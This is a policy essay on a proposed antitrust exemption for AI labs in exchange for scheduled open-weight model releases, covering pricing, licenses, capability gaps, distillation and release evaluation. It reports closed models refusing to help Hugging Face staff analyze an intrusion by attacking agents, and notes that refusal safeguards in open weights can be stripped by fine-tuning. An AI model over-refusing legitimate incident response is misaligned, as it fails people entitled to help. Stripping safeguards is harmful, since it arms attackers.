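OpenAI would give up relatively little. It has already published gpt-oss, and Sam Altman presented the release as a way to get the world building on "an open AI stack created in the United States", according to Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025). In July 2026 it also signed an open letter defending open-weight models, though it was not an initial signer. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signers.

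But OpenAI has little reason to make concessions for antitrust protection that it says it doesn't need. Its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to be about safety cooperation, not slowing development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Altman has said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

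A fixed schedule would also take away OpenAI's freedom to choose when to publish and to judge the risks itself. OpenAI might accept the trade if another model like gpt-oss satisfied the duty. The public would then gain a dependable timetable, but perhaps no better models than OpenAI would have released anyway.

Enacting the trade could make its protection more valuable to OpenAI. Once Congress had exempted cooperation by labs that publish models, a plaintiff could argue that the same cooperation must be illegal for labs that don't. The argument isn't strong, since much of this conduct is probably legal already, but it would worry lawyers. That worry would be a bad source of leverage, because it could discourage labs from sharing warnings they now share freely. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that the exemption implies nothing about the legality of conduct it doesn't cover.

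Anthropic wants protection more. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) noted that within hours of Amodei's request for a waiver, other lab leaders, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had endorsed versions of the idea. The request has since become a liability. Stan reported that the four consumers who sued the AI companies in September based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver. It would now be awkward for Anthropic to coordinate without a waiver. The Act may not help with that lawsuit, though, because it has no clause covering past conduct.

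Anthropic may have other cooperation to protect. It runs Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members get exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral, an April analysis in ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Anthropic would also lose more from the trade. By late July 2026 it had refused to release any open-weight model, as Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) noted, and it did not sign the open letter when OpenAI and Google changed their minds. Chinese labs have particularly targeted its models, so it would benefit more from shared warnings, but it would also risk more by publishing weights that its copiers could study.

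The inequality leaves out part of Anthropic's objection. If Amodei's worry about losing control of published weights is sincere, a bigger legal benefit won't resolve it. A strict evaluation might, since he has said that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are good for users. Anthropic would probably be more comfortable than OpenAI with a slow and demanding evaluator, but the developers waiting for the models would not be.

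Labs that already publish open-weight models would give up the least in this trade. Google has its Gemma models, and Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Tech Policy Press reported. If either joined, Congress would be granting an antitrust exemption partly in return for models the lab would have released anyway. Congress would still get a release schedule, which matters if the authors are right that unpredictability drives developers away. Meta's abandoned Llama family shows that a voluntary release program can stop. Anthropic would add the most new open-weight models, but it would also be the hardest lab to persuade.

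### Narrow or broad

Congress would therefore have trouble choosing how much protection to offer. An exemption for sharing warnings would do little harm to competition, but it probably wouldn't persuade the labs to release a strong open-weight model every year. Permission to delay products together might persuade them, but antitrust officials have the most reason to oppose it.

New guidance from the agencies could further reduce what the labs would give in return for a safe harbor, depending on its terms. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed that the agencies treat research collaborations as safe when the participants' market share is below 25%, aicentral reported. That threshold would help startups, but the leading labs together would very likely exceed it, so they would still want protection from Congress.

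Requiring labs to publish their models in return for the narrow exemption would also weaken security, because some labs would refuse and share fewer warnings about Chinese distillation. If those warnings protect the country, Congress should want every lab to share them, including those that refuse to publish.

Congress could avoid that by splitting the exemption. Any company could share warnings under Section 3(a)(1) without owing anything, and only labs that used Section 3(a)(2) to hold back their products would have to publish open-weight models. This would be somewhat fair, since labs that restricted the supply of frontier models would have to increase the supply of less advanced ones. It would also keep the sharing of warnings, which has the best security case of anything in the bill, out of the bargaining. The drawback is that the exemption would produce no open-weight releases if the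 labs never wanted to delay products together.

The split also leaves unanswered the harder question of whether open models below the frontier can make up for weaker competition at the frontier. They would help some people a great deal. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in September 2025 that an open model "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). A company that summarizes medical records could run last year's open model at close to the cost of computing, whatever the frontier labs charged for this year's models.

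But a bank that needs the newest model to find flaws in its software gets nothing from last year's model. If three labs agreed to hold the newest model back, the bank would lose and a different customer, the medical startup, would gain. Open models restrain the prices of frontier models only when they are good enough for customers to switch to.

The labs are also tied to the market below the frontier through their investors. As aicentral points out, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Both investors would be among the biggest hosts of American open-weight models, but they would have less reason than Together AI, a specialist host, to promote a free model that takes business from a lab they partly own.

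Courts would not make this exchange on their own, so the Manhattan Institute is at least right to ask Congress for it. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), the Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement that reduces competition in one part of the economy by claiming that it increases competition in another, and said that such a choice is for Congress to make.

### The AT&T consent decree

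The United States has once before let a dominant technology company keep its position on the condition that it share its inventions. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones, and asked a court to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. They settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without royalties, and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

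*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) examines the 7,820 patents covered by the royalty-free terms. It compares how often other companies' later patents cited these patents with how often they cited similar ones from the same years and technical fields. Citations of Bell's patents rose after the decree, which suggests that more companies were building on its inventions. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

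The increase came only outside telecommunications. In telephone equipment, free patents made no measurable difference because the Bell System bought mostly from its own factory, so a competitor with a better switch had almost nobody to sell it to. If the trade worked similarly, open-weight models would help startups in medicine, law or manufacturing but would not bring new competitors to the frontier. That supports the Manhattan Institute's hope for a wider market below the frontier, but it weakens the argument that the releases would compensate for joint delays at the frontier.

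The comparison may make the trade look better than it is, because the decree kept AT&T out of the fields where the newcomers succeeded. A startup that used Bell's transistor patents to make hearing aids did not have to compete with Bell. The frontier labs already sell coding assistants and other business tools, and the trade would not stop them from entering any market where a startup had succeeded using their weights.

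Publishing weights would also give up more secrecy than licensing patents did. A patent is public from the day the government grants it, so AT&T gave up royalties but few secrets. A lab that publishes weights reveals them to Chinese labs as well as American startups. The decree also required free licenses only for inventions AT&T had already made, and let it charge reasonable royalties on later ones. A release schedule would apply to models the labs have not trained yet, so it could reduce what they will spend on them, though not by much if each model had a year or more to earn back its cost before release.

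The government also had much more power over AT&T than it has over the labs. AT&T agreed to the decree because it might otherwise have lost Western Electric, while a lab that turned down the trade would only forgo an exemption it has never had.

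## Whether scheduled American releases could compete

A lab that accepted the trade would still have to persuade developers to use what it published. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think developers choose Chinese models because they are cheap and because American releases come too irregularly to plan around. American companies can probably match many Chinese prices. Amazon, which had no duty to publish anything, now offers an open-weight model for slightly less than a leading Chinese one. Timing is harder because, to beat the Chinese models, a lab would have to publish within a few months, while its model was still earning money and Chinese labs could still learn from it.

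### How hosts set the price

The lowest price per million tokens that covers a host's costs is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{h}{q\,u}$$

where $h$ is the hourly cost of a machine, $q$ is the number of tokens, in millions, that it can produce in an hour, and $u$ is the share of that capacity that customers use.

Suppose a machine costs $40 an hour and can produce 20 million tokens in that time. The host breaks even at $2 per million tokens if the machine is always busy and at $4 if it is idle half the time. If one host charges $8, another can charge $6 and still make money, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is only a little above cost. Their prices don't have to cover the cost of training the model because they didn't pay for it, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to recover their training costs from what they charge.

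The same calculation applies to American open-weight models. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model. According to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*, Amazon's cloud service charges $1 per million input tokens, $3 per million output tokens, and 3 cents per million input tokens that it has already processed and stored. The price for stored input matters because coding agents reread the same files at every step. An agent that read 200,000 new tokens, reread 5 million stored ones and wrote 50,000 would cost 50 cents to run.

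In Amazon's own coding tests, the average task cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Kimi solved 77.9% of one set of problems and Ergo solved 74.2%. If those success rates also held for the tasks that Amazon priced, each solved task would cost $1.90 with Ergo and $2.03 with Kimi, and Ergo's cost advantage would shrink from 11% to 6%.

Kimi isn't the cheapest Chinese model, though. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of processing 100 million tokens during a simulated cyberattack. At the developers' own prices, those tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Proportionally, GLM-5.2's cost was much closer to Claude's than to DeepSeek's. Ergo could not match DeepSeek's price, because 100 million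 tokens would cost $3 even if all of them qualified for Amazon's lowest rate.

State support may explain some of this. The memo mentions Chinese subsidies. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), summarizing an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes an $8 billion state fund that backs DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. But subsidies to DeepSeek do not cover an American host's electricity. If American hosts can sell DeepSeek's model for about what DeepSeek charges, the low price comes from an efficient design, which American labs can study in the published weights.

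The institute's newsletter says the trade would put American models on "the same low-cost economics as Chinese ones". Whether this is true of an older frontier model depends on how much computing the model needs. Part of the $85 for Claude is Anthropic's margin, which competition among hosts would remove. The rest is the cost of computing, which those hosts would also have to pay. Outsiders don't know how much of the price is margin and how much is computing.

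Also, fewer organizations can host a very large model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for it uses at least 64 specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. A hospital that wants to keep its records in the building would get a much weaker model than the headline comparisons suggest.

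Open models seem to have lowered closed models' prices as well. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of performance similar to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. Mozilla gives open models much of the credit, but it campaigns for them, and better chips would have lowered prices anyway. Despite open models' low prices, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure that Tom's Hardware cites.

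### Licenses

Hosts can compete only if the license permits it. American labs start at a disadvantage regardless of quality, because far fewer of their large releases carry a permissive license such as Apache 2.0.

Ergo's license allows commercial use, but companies that sell access to AI models and belong to a group earning more than $20 million a year need a separate deal with Amazon, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). That requirement probably covers every host large enough to push down Amazon's price. For now, Amazon chooses to keep Ergo cheap because it makes its money on cloud services and chips, and Ergo serves as advertising for both.

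Chinese labs have begun to restrict their largest models too. @IT reports that Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model under Apache 2.0 but limited commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. The memo's count of licenses gives every release equal weight, so it barely reflects the terms of the few largest models. An American lab that released a comparable model under Apache 2.0 could now offer better terms than its Chinese competitors.

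Labs would lose less profit if Congress let them use a license like Ergo's, because they could charge the big hosts or turn them away. But the price competition that the proposal depends on would mostly disappear.

### Do irregular releases drive developers away?

American releases have been irregular. OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in August 2025, was the company's first open-weight release in more than five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time*. @IT reported that Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's, and never published those of a larger model called Behemoth.

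There is much less evidence that scheduling is why developers chose Chinese models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company used Qwen because of its speed, price and quality, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. In July 2026, 179 startups wrote to the White House to defend their access to foreign open-weight models on grounds of cost, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Quality is a simpler explanation than scheduling. The best open-weight models were usually Chinese, and developers adopted gpt-oss quickly even though OpenAI had gone years without an open release.

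Chinese labs are under no obligation to release models on a schedule. RedMonk found that the wait between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights has generally been getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons. But several Chinese labs compete with one another and release models often, so if Alibaba keeps its best model closed, a developer can move to Moonshot or DeepSeek. One American lab with a fixed release date each year might be less dependable than several Chinese labs without one.

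A schedule would matter most to organizations that can't use Chinese models. Understanding AI spoke to several people whose employers ruled out Qwen for branding or compliance reasons. Such a company has good reason to ask whether a successor is coming before it spends months adapting an American model. Its standard for quality is also lower, since a new release only has to beat Ergo and the other models the company is allowed to use.

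### How far behind are open-weight models?

For everyone else, an American release has to beat the best Chinese open-weight model, so how old the American model can be depends on how far the Chinese one trails the closed frontier. The memo uses AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a web application, across four levels from beginner to expert. It then looked for a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

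The seven-month figure comes from a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The range of 4 to 7 months covers both this test and AISI's short tasks, and the gap was wider on this test. AISI gives the network test less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model with the hacking skill may still get stuck for lack of long-range planning. The 2025 figure comes from AISI's unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025.

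AISI also warned that the result did not show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April. Kimi K3 has not clearly matched them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American evaluation but was far behind the leading American models. That evaluation also tested models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire put K3 about six months behind on cyber tasks.

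The newest estimate of the gap in general ability is smaller. For each open model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points matched a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one.

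These lags grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The average lag over several months will therefore be larger than the lag on release day.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models are 4 to 6 months behind when the questions are public but 8 to 10 months behind when they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones are probably the better guide. Mozilla's September estimate was 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla also found that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year, but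 two fitted curves are a weak basis for that forecast.

Closed labs also use their best models internally before selling them, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. That adjustment is right for measuring who is ahead in research, but it doesn't matter for the proposed trade, because the release delay starts when a lab first sells access to a model.

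### How old could a release be?

Six months is a reasonable middle estimate of the gap. Under it, a lab would face these choices:

| Release delay | Compared with the best Chinese open-weight model | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months ahead | Gives away its newest product |
| 3 months | 3 months ahead | Gives away a model that is still earning money as a service |
| 6 months | About equal | Gives away an older model that some customers still pay for |
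| 12 months | 6 months behind | Little |

The labs could easily accept a twelve-month delay, but competitors would already have beaten the model by the time its weights came out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so that schedule would put the release of its weights in November 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched it on AISI's short cyber tasks by April 2026.

Even a three-month delay would have been too long this year, though it looks better in the table. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 reached the public around June 9, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched or passed it by November 4 at the latest. If Anthropic had released Fable 5's weights in early September, the model would have led the open-weight models for at most two months. Fable 5.1 came out around September 1, and Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with it in 64 days, before a three-month delay would have ended.

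A lab's open release would also compete with its own paid models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so a three-month-old model would be roughly one version behind the one it was selling. Amazon can publish Ergo immediately because it earns money when customers rent its machines, while Anthropic funds its research largely by selling access to its models.

How often labs publish matters too. Let $g$ be the capability gap, $d$ the release delay and $k$ the time between releases, all in months. Just before each new release, the newest American model that anyone can download is $d + k$ months old. To stay ahead of the Chinese models the whole time, American labs need

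$$d + k \le g.$$

If the gap is six months, a lab could hold the lead by publishing a model every three months, each one three months after its first sale. One release a year could not hold the lead even with no delay, because each model would be twelve months old by the time the next one came out. Congress could reduce this problem by staggering the release dates. If four labs each published once a year, three months apart, developers would get a new American model every quarter. Each lab would still have to publish within three months of the first sale, and all four would need to be near the frontier.

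An American model can be useful without being the best. RedMonk argues that once models are good enough for a job, further ability matters less, and that open-weight models reached this point between April and July 2026. A year-old Claude might satisfy a company that summarizes contracts and doesn't trust Chinese weights. But that company can already use Ergo, which Amazon published voluntarily and which is about as capable as the best closed model of six months ago, so a twelve-month schedule would add little.

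### How much has distillation helped Chinese labs?

The labs' other reason for keeping older models closed is fear that Chinese competitors would learn from them. Those competitors already learn a good deal through the labs' own services. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is more than ten times the number it disclosed in February, so either the practice has grown or Anthropic has become better at detecting it. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million of those reported in September, and that it was targeting the models' skills in software engineering and long tasks.

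*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 in which Chinese researchers explain how to distill leading models, including without permission.

The White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of how much distillation helps. Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable only in the last stages of training. According to McGuire, the White House also said Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If both accusations are true, nobody can tell from K3's scores how much distillation and the chips each contributed.

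The Manhattan Institute memo reports that the National Security Agency and other agencies warned in September of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. The warning supports the claim that distillation is widespread, but the scale of distillation doesn't show how many months it saves those companies.

According to Just Security, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to 4 to 6 months. Meserole speaks for the companies that want protection from distillation, and the testimony doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of other improvements at Chinese labs.

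The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to make that separation. According to ChinaTalk, it reasoned that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which past progress suggests should put them about 13 months ahead. It then used results such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 months, or half of that lead, by copying. Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Just Security identifies him as affiliated with the institute, so this is probably the same estimate.

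The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that others observe, which is encouraging. But the estimate relies on limited evidence about how well distillation works at the frontier. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. A lab trying to match Claude across every kind of work would need far more data and might gain less. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and points to original research published by Chinese labs.

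ByteDance is a rare example of a Chinese company choosing not to distill. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told employees in July that the company would stop relying on distillation because copying would never let it overtake the leaders, and he acknowledged that the decision was making it fall behind. This is one executive's account, which reached the Hindustan Times through a Chinese technology blog, but Zhang had little reason to exaggerate the harm to the company.

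A better test may be under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning that their models write before answering, and have become better at detecting distillers. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the Institute for Progress is right and the measures hold, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier on release than K3 had been, but Moonshot may have collected its data before the measures took effect.

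### What published weights would add

Publishing the weights would do more than make distillation easier. A distiller must already have a capable model to train on the answers it collects, but a company that downloads the weights can copy the model and continue training it, so it starts with all the training the original developer paid for. It can also read the full reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide.

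American companies know how useful it is to learn from another developer's model because they do it with Chinese models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that the developer of Inkling could lawfully learn from Kimi, while the terms for GPT and Claude forbid the same use. The trade could give American startups a similar right to learn from American models. A license could deny Chinese labs that right, but it would do little to stop companies that already break the terms of service.

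How much a release would add to what American labs already lose through distillation depends on the model's age. A twelve-month-old model would probably add little, because Chinese labs would have better ones of their own by the time it came out. They might still learn something from its design or its visible reasoning, but much of that knowledge spreads anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

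A release recent enough to compete would also help Chinese labs. If it were three months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model, it would give them a model three months better than their best published one. They would have gained part of that improvement anyway by distilling the service, but the better American labs' defenses against distillation are, the more publication gives away. Publication could also erase the next release's lead. If Chinese labs used the weights to cut the gap from six months to three, another American model published three months after its launch would only match theirs.

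Labs could partly avoid this by competing on size and running cost instead of raw ability. An American lab could use its frontier model to train a much smaller one and publish that under Apache 2.0. A good model with 5 billion parameters would be cheap to run and would compete with Qwen at the sizes developers download most. Chinese labs would learn much less from it than from a retired flagship. But a small model would not replace Kimi for a company that needs an agent to work on a large program for hours.

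The trade would also become easier if the labs kept distillers out. With a 13-month lead over Chinese models, the labs could publish a model every six months, seven months after first selling it, and still stay ahead. At this year's pace, Anthropic would have replaced each model twice before publishing it. Cooperation under the safe harbor might help the labs keep distillers out, but Anthropic reported its 90–99% reduction without any new antitrust exemption.

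## When a model is safe enough to publish

A three-month-old American model might win developers back from Moonshot, but under the trade an independent evaluator would have to approve it before the lab published the weights. The lab would already have been selling the model as a service for those three months, but approving the weights is a bigger decision because a lab can fix mistakes in a service but not in copies people have downloaded.

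### What changes when the weights are public

Suppose a lab learns that criminals are using its model to write ransomware. If the model runs only on servers the lab controls, the lab can search its records for similar requests, close the accounts, add a filter and, as a last resort, switch the model off. If the lab has published the weights, it can't see the requests or take back the criminals' copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models "come with no undo button". A license that forbids misuse adds little protection. Meta's license prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

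In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, the startup that published Inkling, does not count trained-in refusals as a durable safeguard, because anyone can remove them. Users can also weaken them by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which small, harmless-looking adaptations damaged a model's safety training, and they warn that standard tests often miss the damage.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts that removing the safeguards sometimes takes only minutes but doesn't think this should excuse open models from safety rules. People can strip the safeguards from closed models too, by distilling or fine-tuning them. This is a good argument for built-in safeguards, since most people who download a model will never remove them. But an evaluator has to worry about the few who will, and should therefore test a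 model as though its refusals were already gone.

The government would still have some power after a bad release. MacCarthy points out that a ban could cover Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, where most people get or run models. A ban would work best against the largest models, because few people own machines that can run them. It would do little about a small model on a criminal's laptop or a copy on a foreign server.

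An evaluator can approve a model next quarter that it turned down in this one, but it can never take an approval back. If it is unsure, it therefore has a reason to wait. Waiting $t$ months for more evidence is worthwhile if

$$pH > bt$$

where $p$ is the probability that the new evidence would reveal a serious danger, $H$ is the harm that the evaluator would then prevent by refusing, and $b$ is what the public gains from each month of earlier access. Suppose, with invented figures, that early access is worth $50 million a month and the harm would be $10 billion. A three-month wait costs $150 million, so it makes sense if the chance of discovering the danger is above 1.5%. The harm that a refusal prevents is much smaller, though, if criminals can already download something equally dangerous.

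### An absolute limit or marginal risk

An evaluator that applied an absolute limit would refuse any model whose dangerous abilities exceeded a fixed level, regardless of what else was available. OpenAI has such a level for hacking, which it calls Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI sells models rated at this level behind safeguards, but an evaluator could use the same level as a ceiling for published weights, which have no lasting safeguards.

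An evaluator could instead ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what models already available make possible. OpenAI judged gpt-oss this way, and Thinking Machines did the same with Inkling. If $x$ is a new model's score on a test of some dangerous ability, $L$ the absolute limit, $y$ the score of the most dangerous model that anyone can already download, and $m$ a small margin, the two rules are

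$$x \le L \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \le y + m.$$

They can give opposite verdicts on the same model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test and its predecessor 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Suppose that these were the best hackers among open-weight models before and after Moonshot published the new weights on November 4, that the absolute limit is 60%, and that the margin is 5 points:

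| Hypothetical American model | Absolute limit | Marginal risk in September | Marginal risk in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 50% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Scores 70% | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Blocking the 70% model in late November would not stop criminals, who could download Kimi instead. Its only effect would be to leave honest users with a Chinese model. This is the best reason to use marginal risk. An absolute limit also requires someone to choose a score, and nobody knows the score at which real harm begins.

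But marginal risk lets the accepted level of danger rise without anyone deciding that it should. Transformer calls it a moving target. With a margin of 5 points, ten labs publishing in turn could raise the available hacking score by 50 points, and every release would pass. A margin of zero would stop American labs from raising the level, but Chinese labs would still raise it.

The comparison has to cover how easily people can use a model as well as how capable it is. If Kimi scores 81% but needs a rack of expensive chips, a model that scores 70% and runs on a laptop would give hacking skills to many more people. Thinking Machines considered whether how easy Inkling is to customize, or its ability to handle images and sound, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

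An early federal study by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions later. Marginal risk is probably still the better test for hacking, since strong tools are already online and defenders can repair software. An absolute limit makes more sense for the ability to make a pandemic virus, because a second public source of that knowledge would still give more people a chance to use it, and a single success could be catastrophic.

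### Capping American models at the Chinese level

In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington reportedly discussed a blunter rule that would cap American open models at the level of Chinese ones. The White House's statements about reviewing models are better documented. On July 14, a senior official did not rule out further executive action on China-related concerns about open-source models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Three weeks later, officials told AI companies that the new voluntary review exempted open-weight models but that they were considering adding them, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

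A cap would almost eliminate the zone that the Manhattan Institute hopes to find. Its proposal needs a model's ability $c$ to be at least $F$, the ability of the best Chinese open-weight model. The cap would add the condition $c \le F$, so only an exact tie would satisfy both, and Chinese labs would in effect decide how good an American open model could be.

A cap on general ability would also block harmless improvements, such as more accurate summaries of medical records. A cap on only hacking and biological weapons abilities would be a marginal risk test that allowed no added risk. American labs could still compete on everything else.

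### Do open models help defenders?

In July 2026, the debate over a possible ban on Chinese models turned to who benefits when powerful models are public. Twenty-five companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta and CrowdStrike, argued in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They also argued that outsiders can examine open models and improve their safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They conceded that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

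Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He denied ever calling for a ban, and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He stressed that nobody can withdraw weights after release. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle the matter case by case.

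Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their arguments are still worth considering separately for computing and biology, because defenders are in very different positions in the two fields.

A company can often repair a flaw in its software within days of finding it, and a strong model helps it search for flaws. Thinking Machines cites a US government contest whose winning team fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities. Researchers also relied largely on open weights to learn how shallow refusal training is. Amodei's best example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials. Defending against one would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up Covid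 vaccines. More copies of the model would not shorten clinical trials by much.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason not to restrict open models yet. Criminals would probably cause visible but limited damage before anything worse, and governments would then react quickly. The same should hold for bioterrorism, since most past attackers were incompetent and AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The main weakness in this argument, which the post concedes, is that attempts are so rare and AI improves so fast that there might be no small attack before AI makes a large one possible.

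Another weakness is that a release can't be undone. After a first attack, Congress could forbid new releases, but the model that the attacker used would still be online, along with any stronger ones that labs had published in the meantime. Waiting for such a warning before restricting releases is reasonable for hacking, where people can repair the damage, but risky for biology.

### The Hugging Face break-in

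The best evidence for the industry letter came from Hugging Face. The agents that broke into its systems in July left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to submit real attack commands to a model to reconstruct the attack, and the closed models refused because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

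GLM-5.2 did the analysis in hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left Hugging Face's systems. The company advises others to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Frustration over the refusals also led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

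Hugging Face's experience is strong evidence that refusals can hurt a victim in an emergency and that a downloadable model can help, but it is weaker evidence for publishing more powerful models. GLM-5.2 was already public and could do the job, which was to read a log rather than find new flaws. An American model of the same ability would have served Hugging Face equally well and added little risk.

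Closed labs can also partly fix the problem by verifying their customers. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded in October, verified defenders can use its models for incident response with fewer blocks. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. A company that applies in advance can wait that long, but the attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend. Approved users may still run into refusals, and Anthropic retains their data by default, so the program doesn't offer the privacy that Hugging Face got from its own servers.

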